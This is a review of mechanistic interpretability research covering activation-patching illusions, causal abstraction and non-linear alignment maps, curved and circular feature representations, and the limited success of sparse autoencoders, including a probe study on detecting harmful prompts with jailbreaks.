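Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. Patching a trained direction in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference. They could find an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual stream reversed the preference, and still did so in the corresponding checks. The same effect may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not appear to store it.

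Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that these effects reflect how networks distribute information and are not illusions. They also claim that the test used by Makelov and colleagues would reject the third value in the simple example. The part of that direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

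This calculation does not refute the test, because it uses a vector of length less than one. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length one, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would increase the discrepancy, but here rescaling eliminates it. The simple example doesn't support the test either, since the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The output is a single number that depends on only one direction, so every patch along that direction succeeds. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels in this example are artificial, because rotating the axes would make the illusory direction the faithful one. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

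The two teams also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same signal, and that three with this effect would together be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the factual recall experiment, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts and so risked overfitting.

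They still agree about where GPT-2 small represents the order of the names. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, obtained about 4% for the MLP layer and 70% for the residual stream, and concluded that the MLP layer carried hardly any of this information. A patch that changes the output may be good enough for controlling the model, but understanding how the model normally works requires further checks like those Makelov and colleagues used.

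### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control a model. Whether uniqueness matters depends on what people want to do with the explanation. In the network with two copies of X, the circuit {A} predicts the output correctly on every ordinary input. But an engineer who removed A to disable the behaviour would fail, because B would still produce it.

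Some philosophers defend explanatory pluralism, the view that the world is too complex for any single explanation to be complete. On this view, different explanations can coexist because they serve different purposes or leave out different details. Pluralism is a good reason to accept both a rough summary of a model and a detailed circuit, but it does not reconcile the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, because those have the same purpose and level of detail.

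The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics are a closer parallel, but only for explanations that no intervention could separate. The two formulations describe the same motion in different terms and make the same predictions about every experiment, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. {A} and {B}, however, predict different results for an experiment that takes a few seconds to run.

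Researchers may not even need to name the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models use the same algorithm by comparing the internal representations of many variants of each model. They built transformers that used six known algorithms to check whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Their similarity score averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sorted the list, but 0.01 between those and the two that counted. For indirect object identification, the score was much higher within the GPT-2 and Pythia families than between them. If this works more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a large one. But to produce variants of GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva altered components outside a known circuit, so their comparison still depends on which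 circuit they start from.

Researchers may not need to choose between explanations to answer a safety question if all the explanations that pass the tests support the same answer. For example, if every circuit that passes includes a particular component, it matters less which circuit is right. But checking for this agreement requires finding the alternative explanations, and current methods usually return only one.

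## Linear representations: the cost of assuming them and of dropping them

Most methods for finding explanations narrow the search by assuming that networks encode features linearly. Linear probes, distributed alignment search and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all rely on this assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis. If it is false, these methods could miss some features and misdescribe others. But without it, one of the main tests of an explanation becomes so easy to pass that passing is almost no evidence for the explanation.

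### Three claims called linearity

Researchers use the word "linear" for at least three different claims:

- Linear readability: a linear probe can detect whether the feature is present.
- One direction per feature: the feature's value is how far the activation extends along a single direction.
- Additivity: the activation is a sum of contributions from separate features, so adding one feature leaves the contributions of the others unchanged.

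A network can satisfy one of these claims and violate another. For example, it might place the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. A straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a linear probe can detect each day, but no single direction gives a day's position on the circle.

A network could store two signs, s₁ and s₂, each +1 or −1, in the single number h = s₁ + 0.1s₂. The contributions add up, but s₂ is not linearly readable. As h takes the values −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, s₂ is −1, +1, −1 and +1, so no single threshold on h can separate the two values of s₂. To find s₂, one has to work out s₁ from the sign of h, subtract it from h, and take the sign of what remains.

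Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define the linear representation hypothesis as two claims: each feature is represented by one direction, and features add together. Olah and Jermyn argued in the same year that the hypothesis requires only addition and scaling, however many dimensions a feature has. Under Olah and Jermyn's definition, the circular representation of the days of the week is not a counterexample.

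### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

The problem with dropping the linearity assumption is clearest in causal abstraction, where researchers conclude that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on matching parts of the two have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes many other methods in the same terms, including activation patching, circuit analysis and SAEs.

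Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the example of a task that compares two pairs of objects. With four binary inputs a, b, c and d, the right answer is "yes" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. One algorithm for this computes P (whether a = b) and Q (whether c = d), and answers "yes" if P and Q agree. A simple network for the task could have four hidden neurons,

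h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(c − d), h₄ = ReLU(d − c)

and answer "yes" if h₁ + h₂ equals h₃ + h₄. An interchange intervention tests whether h₁ and h₂ together represent P:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on a base input, 1, 1, 0, 1. Only the first pair is equal, so both answer "no".
2. Run them on a source input, 0, 1, 0, 0, whose first pair is unequal.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input again, but give P its value from the source input. Both pairs now count as unequal, so the answer changes to "yes".
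4. Run the network on the base input again, but copy h₁ and h₂ from the source run. Both sums are now 1, so the network also answers "yes".

The two match here and for every other pair of inputs. Copying only h₁ would have left the network's output at "no", so h₁ alone does not represent P.

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neuron. A network might code "equal" as 1 and "unequal" as 0, and store the results P and Q in two neurons, u = P + Q and v = P − Q. Neither neuron matches P, but (u + v)/2 does. An alignment map is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates such as (u + v)/2. To intervene on P, researchers apply the map, overwrite the coordinate for P, and apply the inverse map to return to ordinary activations.

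Choosing which maps to allow is an assumption about how the network encodes information. Leaving the neurons as they are assumes that each variable has its own neurons. Allowing rotations, or linear maps in general, assumes linear encoding, while allowing every invertible map assumes almost nothing. In a network trained on the pair-comparison task, Geiger and others could not match groups of neurons to P and Q but succeeded after rotating the activations.

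### What unrestricted maps can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that unrestricted maps make this test trivial. Their theorem has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. Finite texts meet this condition.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
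3. For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's activations produces that output.
4. The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

Under these conditions, every algorithm that performs the task has an alignment map that gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some output layers can never rank certain tokens first, but this seems rare in practice.

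The proof builds the map one layer at a time. In a layer that is supposed to contain P, it works roughly as follows:

1. Choose new coordinates so that each one, taken alone, identifies the input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. Any coordinate can then stand for P, since knowing the input is enough to work out P.
2. An interchange intervention takes the coordinate for P from the source run and the rest from the base run. These now point to two different inputs, so the combination never occurs in an ordinary run, and we are free to choose which activations the inverse map sends it to.
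3. The combination identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would answer after the same intervention. Let the inverse map send it to activations that make the network give that answer. There are infinitely many of these, so different combinations never have to share one.

The map is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only converts them into outputs. So a perfect score is no evidence that the network computes P.

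The theorem's fifth condition requires the network to get the task right. People often leave this out when they summarise the theorem as showing that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. The proof needs the condition only for runs without an intervention, so a network that cannot do the task might still pass a test made up of interventions.

### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

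Sutter and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They trained reversible neural networks as non-linear alignment maps and compared them with linear ones. In a small perceptron trained to compare pairs, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that P and Q are harder to find there. Non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared. On a perceptron with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80%.

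The next experiment used indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm being tested checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses the answer accordingly. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, even though the two smallest models never learned the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was close to perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own, and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

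The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it. The trained maps had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in their training data. They did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the usual held-out test would not have exposed this failure. In the pair-comparison task, an algorithm that begins by copying the first object stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm, since the network's activations do seem to contain the necessary information.

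### An older argument about rocks and walls

Philosophers had a similar dispute about when a physical system runs a program. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, while a rock goes through the physical states r₁, r₂, r₃. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂", the rock has run the program. John Searle claimed in the early 1990s that, in this sense, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

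David Chalmers replied that matching one sequence of events is not enough, and the rock fails both of his further requirements. First, the system must be one that would still have followed the program if its inputs or states had been different. Second, the program's state usually has several components, and separate parts of the system must correspond to them and affect each other in the same way.

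Interchange interventions test this sort of "what if" question, so the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is in one respect more troubling than Putnam's argument. The map passes the counterfactual test that the rock fails, because an unrestricted map can redefine what counts as a part.

### Implementation relative to a class of maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the choice of maps matters, and they define a system as implementing an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. On their account, if that class is too broad, systems would be credited with representations they do not have.

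In one of their examples, this happens even in a tiny circuit for the pair-comparison task, with two main components. One computes P, and the other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Nothing in the circuit computes Q, but we could define Q as whether the two components agree, which always gives the right value. With this definition, the circuit is equivalent to the algorithm that computes P and Q separately. But to set P to "unequal" without changing Q, we would have to replace the second component with one that computes whether c and d differ. It seems odd to call this changing the value of one variable.

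Geiger, Harding and Icard think the right class of maps depends on what we want from an explanation, and that generalisation and prediction are the best guides. They list three conditions for a state to represent a property: it contains information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. In their view, linear maps have served well. As of August 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly.

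This is a reasonable defence of causal abstraction, but it depends on an assumption about encoding that needs its own support, so interventions alone cannot show which algorithm a network implements. Sutter and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They suggest using linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

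### Linear maps can also mislead

Allowing only linear maps rules out lookup tables but not every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates inputs by some property and another that changes the output.

For example, suppose a model's activations include a number g, which is −2 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 2 if it is feminine, and that no later part of the model uses g. Another number, n, determines whether the next verb is singular (negative) or plural (positive), and is −1 for sentences about one man or one woman. If we patch along the direction halfway between g and n, from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, we add 2 to both numbers. This changes (g, n) from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), and the model now predicts "are" instead of "is". Gender appears to control whether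 the verb is singular or plural, even though the model never uses g.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can exploit two such directions whenever the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. A rotation can also do this under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1b, they trained a map that made this nonsensical gender rule appear to work. The result is harmless in itself because nobody would seriously propose that rule.

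Their other main example is more worrying. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one to the tens column, and a benchmark for interpretability methods includes this carry as a variable that a model might have. Earlier searches using rotations had not found it in Llama-3.1-8B, which answers such sums almost perfectly. A search using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation found two dimensions that seemed to contain it, and patching them raised or lowered answers by 10, as expected. But deleting both dimensions reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

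The geometry is better evidence than ablation, which is not decisive here because the model might have a second way to carry. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. When the researchers repeated the analysis on subject–verb agreement, which the model does perform, the corresponding directions could line up. Studies that use alignment maps can easily add this check, and high intervention accuracy is much less convincing without it.

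### Days and months on a circle

Keeping the assumption also has drawbacks, especially if "linear" means one direction per feature. Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, such as separate features for different breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates are dependent, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and because both coordinates are usually non-zero at the same time.

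By grouping similar items in SAE dictionaries, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in GPT-2 small, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. If we number the days from Monday = 0, the position of day α is

circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Each day takes up 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4. Adding three days therefore means rotating by about 154 degrees, which takes Monday to Thursday.

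To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 prompts about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. They then moved the model's representation of the starting day to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. A method that looked only for single directions could have found parts of this structure, but not the circle.

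*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around a circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The circle of months is present where the model reads "August", but there is no reliable circle at the final token in layer 18, where the addition takes place. The circle appears at the final token only from about layer 22.

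The model represents months on a circle, but that circle does not reveal how the model adds. Patching between tasks provides evidence for this. When the researchers took the relevant activations from a question about months and inserted them into an ordinary sum, the model output the predicted total in over 60% of cases (counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches) and never output a month. The circles it uses for addition have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On a circle of period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 14 is at the same point as 4 and the position gives the last digit.

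### A ring or seven points

The weekday circle may not even be continuous. Engels and colleagues saw "very early on Monday" shift slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggested that positions between the days represent time. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), found that distances along such curves match differences in the model's behaviour. (A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent.)

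Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in several ways, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B:

- Moving steadily around the circle in an early layer changed the model's behaviour in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Steering near the output, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, gave smoother results.
- Times of day shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.
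- Moving a day halfway towards its neighbour changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in another direction changed it by one to two hours.
- When a prompt was unsure between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, not along it.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. This partly restores the case for one direction per feature, because "Monday" and "Tuesday" could each have their own direction in the same plane. But the result may apply only to concepts with a few distinct values. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work, and they acknowledge that it is still unclear how reliably low sensitivity identifies activations that occur naturally.

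Their experiments also support additivity. In excerpts from web pages, representations of the same day were widely scattered. The researchers substituted all seven days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations from each one. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius, and seven clear clusters appeared. Most of the surrounding text's effect was therefore to add roughly the same vector whichever day was mentioned.

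### Onion codes

The best counterexample to linear readability comes from much smaller recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps everything it needs in a single list of numbers. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols, expecting to find a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence.

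The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, used a different code. Each symbol had a direction, and its position determined the size of its contribution, as in h = s₁ + 0.1s₂. To read the sequence, one has to remove the contributions one at a time, like the layers of an onion. Any single direction mixes contributions from several positions, so a linear probe or a linear intervention cannot isolate one position. Onion codes therefore violate linear readability, but not additivity, because the contributions are still summed.

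Networks with 128 or more units learned the expected linear subspaces, although these were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. This suggests that networks learn onion codes because they are short of space. Large language models have far more dimensions but also far more to store, so these experiments do not settle whether such codes occur in them.

A feature can also look non-linear because the researcher chose the wrong variable. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that a transformer trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes worked well if they predicted whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of whether it was black. Converting one description into the other requires an exclusive or of the piece's colour and whose turn it is, which no linear probe can compute from two separate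 binary features.

### Curved features in larger models

Research in 2026 has added many examples of curved features in language models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that these features are ubiquitous, because so many concepts vary smoothly. When they moved activations along the curves for colour and temperature, the models' descriptions also changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues did not find this kind of continuity for weekdays.

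Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, found a map of the night sky in most of the open models they examined, which had around 100 billion weights. They could recover the positions of objects left out of the fit with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses. A sphere needs at least three dimensions, so one direction is not enough to represent this map.

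Models also compute with curved representations. To break lines of text in the right places, a model must track how many characters it has written. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that the model represents these counts along a rippled curve, which several components together transform. The ripples are a compromise, since a straight line would need only one dimension but would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

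These findings count more against some of the three claims than others. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examined how models represent quantities such as the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of code and the column of a table. The representations lie on curves, yet linear probes could decode the quantities in every model and task studied. For bracket depth and table columns, a single direction contained over 90% of the variance in the middle and later layers, so describing them with one direction is a close but imperfect approximation.

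Additivity may also survive in a modified form. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model represents the average and spread of numbers it has seen. The direction a probe needs changes with the average, so no fixed direction is enough. The paper hypothesises that the activation is still a sum of curved contributions, one for each quantity.

| Finding | Can a linear probe read it? | One direction? | Do contributions add up? |
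|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week in language models | Yes | No, unless each day counts as a feature | Largely |
| Onion codes in the smallest recurrent networks | No | No | Yes |
| Bracket depth and table columns | Yes | Approximately | Not tested |

### What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained

An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few fixed directions, so it can only approximate a curved feature. If a feature can lie anywhere on a circle, and the dictionary has 12 evenly spaced directions of which only one can be active at a time, the best choice of direction leaves up to 6.7% of the activation's squared length unexplained, and 2.3% on average. Using two neighbouring directions at once removes the error but doubles the number of active directions, which the training penalty discourages. Seven directions are enough if the feature only ever occurs at seven points on the circle.

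Real SAEs also leave part of the activation unexplained, which Engels, Riggs Smith and Tegmark (2025) called "dark matter". Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite it among the evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. But this error has other possible causes, including rare features missing from the dictionary and shrinkage caused by the training penalty. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error, which suggests that much of it does not come from non-linear encodings. The error is a good reason to doubt that an SAE describes the activation completely, but it is weak evidence about what causes the gap.

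Curved features also make a dictionary harder to interpret, even when it reconstructs them well. In Gemma-2-2B, most of the leading SAE features for bracket depth divided the curve neatly. One responded at depth zero, another grew with depth, and others peaked at particular depths. For the size of numbers, however, the features responded erratically and none rose steadily with the number. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* treats the discrete features and the curve as sometimes equivalent descriptions, but calls splitting the curve into many small pieces a "complexity tax". Someone who sees only the pieces might never notice that they form a curve.

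### Exceptions or the rule

The claim that every feature has a single direction now has too many counterexamples to treat them as exceptions. They include cycles, positions in space, counts and other quantities with a natural order. Single directions may still be the right description for features that are simply present or absent, and Engels and colleagues were unsure why their search did not find more interpretable multidimensional features.

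Additivity and linear readability have held up much better in large language models, partly because of the methods researchers use. Principal component analysis, linear probes and distributed alignment search all detect structure in linear subspaces. If a model used an onion code, these methods would probably do poorly, and researchers might conclude that the feature was absent. Non-linear methods would find it, but a success with them would be hard to believe because of the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues. The lack of known non-linear variables in large models is therefore only modest evidence that there are none.

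### Which restrictions could be justified

Ideally, researchers would justify a restriction on alignment maps without assuming what they are trying to find out. The standard argument for linear maps is that attention modules and MLPs begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so they can use linearly encoded information immediately. This is a sensible reason to start with linear subspaces, preferably of several dimensions. Feucht and colleagues used subspaces of up to 16 dimensions, which can contain circular representations. But later steps can decode information that is not linearly readable, and parasite features show that a linear map can connect things that the model keeps separate.

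Another option is to limit a map's complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a powerful probe can learn a task that the network itself does not perform, and they never agreed on how much complexity to allow. Comparing against random networks is again a useful minimum test. The eight-layer maps fail it for indirect object identification, while linear maps do much better.

Researchers could also require interventions to produce activations that occur in ordinary runs. In the four-neuron network above, the patched values 0, 1, 0, 1 meet this requirement because the network produces them for the input 0, 1, 0, 1. The requirement would block the theorem's proof, which sends every patched state to activations that no ordinary input produces. But it may be too strict for a language model, where a legitimate combination of features might never have occurred. A looser version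 would need a reliable way to measure how unusual an activation is.

The most convincing restriction is to require that a map work outside its training conditions. The maps for indirect object identification failed with unfamiliar names, but Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums and then used them to change a model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. There is no reason to expect a lookup table for sums to work on months. However, they had to make the features ten times stronger than normal, which they take as a sign that these features alone may not fully override the model's later computations.

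## What sparse autoencoders have failed to do

Many researchers hoped that the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would contain the model's own features. A complete dictionary would then list everything the model can represent, and someone could search it for dangerous entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites early hopes that such a list might even let people check that "a model will never lie".

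Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers cannot check an SAE's dictionary against them. They have instead tested whether SAEs help with practical tasks, and have compared dictionaries with each other and with partly random ones. Most of the results have been disappointing, though some are less damaging than the papers' main claims suggest.

### Detecting harmful requests

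In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of SAEs on a safety task. They wanted a classifier that could detect harmful intent from the activations of a chat model, Gemma 2 9B, even if the user's prompt used a trick that the classifier had never seen. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because an ordinary linear probe can use every coordinate of the activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few dictionary items should be less likely to do this, if those items are meaningful concepts.

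The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to make a model drop its safeguards. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless prompts that looked harmful. The team measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

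The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 in training and over 0.999 under the new conditions. A probe using a single dictionary item could not fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 items could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse under the new conditions. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

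The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This probe could use every coordinate, so a limit on the number of items cannot explain its errors. On familiar kinds of prompt, it scored only about 0.002 below a probe on the original activations. Under the new conditions, the gap was 0.048, or 0.039 with the SAE that had seen chat data. The reconstruction had therefore lost information about harmful intent that mattered mainly when conditions changed.

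Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that sparse probes are a poor test of a dictionary. Even a perfect dictionary might not make the probes generalise better, because the best classifier may depend on many concepts. This is a good objection to the probes that used only a few dictionary items, but not to the reconstruction experiment, because a complete decomposition would have kept the information the ordinary probe used. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that SAEs ought to help with tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not captured the right concepts. The team later moved away from basic research on SAEs, partly because of this result.

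### Probing under difficult conditions

One task might have been a bad match for SAEs, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets of yes/no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the central experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

With so many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probes will beat ordinary probes by luck. To guard against this, the researchers simulated someone who picks whichever of five ordinary probing methods does best on validation data, then records its score on separate test data. They repeated the process with SAE probes as extra options, which should raise the average test score if SAEs are useful. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated person chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average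 score fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four harder settings in which they expected SAEs to help:

- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Unbalanced data, with between 5% and 95% of the examples positive.
- Wrong labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Changed conditions, with test prompts that differed systematically from the training prompts, for example because they were in another language.

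Validation data would be misleading when labels are wrong or conditions change, so in those two settings the study compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe. SAEs did not improve the average result in any of the four settings.

One dictionary item shows how a probe can fail when conditions change. The item, automatically labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99. After translation into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the item did not respond to the French phrase at all. It had learned something closer to an English expression than to the concept in its label.

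An earlier study by Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for SAEs, which may be due to its choice of baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues limited every probe to the last token of a prompt, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt while the baselines still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information across tokens.

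SAEs had one clear success. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a panel of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single item from an SAE's dictionary agreed with the panel much more often than a linear probe trained on the original labels did. The SAE had learned the item without seeing any labels, so it could not have learned their mistakes. However, researchers could also find mislabelled sentences by checking where the linear probe disagreed with the dataset.

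### Steering and detecting named concepts

Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations, for example by adding a multiple of some direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods for steering and for detecting concepts in text. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from published labels for SAE features. Each concept had 144 training examples, made up of text containing the concept, written by a language model, and ordinary responses.

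One of the simplest competitors was difference-in-means, which uses the direction

v = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it)

Projecting an activation onto v detects the concept, and adding a multiple of v to the activation steers the model towards it. A language model gave each steered response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

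| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE, item chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, item chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

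Bad labels explain most of the failure at detection. Using the training examples instead of the labels to choose the dictionary item closed about 90% of the gap to difference-in-means, and Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels. This is a limited defence of SAEs, because anyone with labelled examples can use difference-in-means, which is simpler, did slightly better and needs no dictionary. The detection test was also fairly easy, since counting words scored 0.914.

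Choosing items this way did not improve steering. Linear probes were excellent at detecting concepts but even worse than SAEs at steering, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept may be poor for controlling it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that SAEs can steer much better than this if researchers choose the right dictionary items. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. They looked for items active on posts with a particular tag, removed those with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They tuned the steering strength separately for each item. On several forums, the results came close to LoRA's score in AxBench but remained below prompting.

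However, the comparison with LoRA is uneven, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts that had a well-matched item in the dictionary, while LoRA was scored on the concepts in AxBench. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, which suggests that theirs were easier. The study is good evidence that some SAE items control what their labels describe, but it does not show that a dictionary will have such an item for whichever concept a user needs.

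### Different dictionaries for the same model

SAE training starts from random weights. If it discovers a model's true features, two runs with different starting weights should produce much the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with a dictionary of 32,768 items, on one layer of Pythia-160m. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired the items across the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the items' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

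Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained in separate runs on the same Pythia layer shared only 42% of their dictionary items. For dictionaries of about 131,000 items trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Training more SAEs helped only a little. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the items in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight, so a single dictionary can miss patterns that another run would find. Some of these unshared items were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

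How much SAEs disagree depends on their design. SAEs that use ReLU and penalise the sum of the coefficients were more consistent than TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* largest coefficients. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement between smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which weakens the hope that scaling up will produce a complete list of features.

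Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each SAE feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another training run. The stable features contained most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. They also reflected low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared across runs, but each SAE divided those subspaces into different features.

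This matters more for compiling a complete list of a layer's features than for giving a rough account of the layer. Weak average effects give little reassurance if the feature of interest is rare but dangerous.

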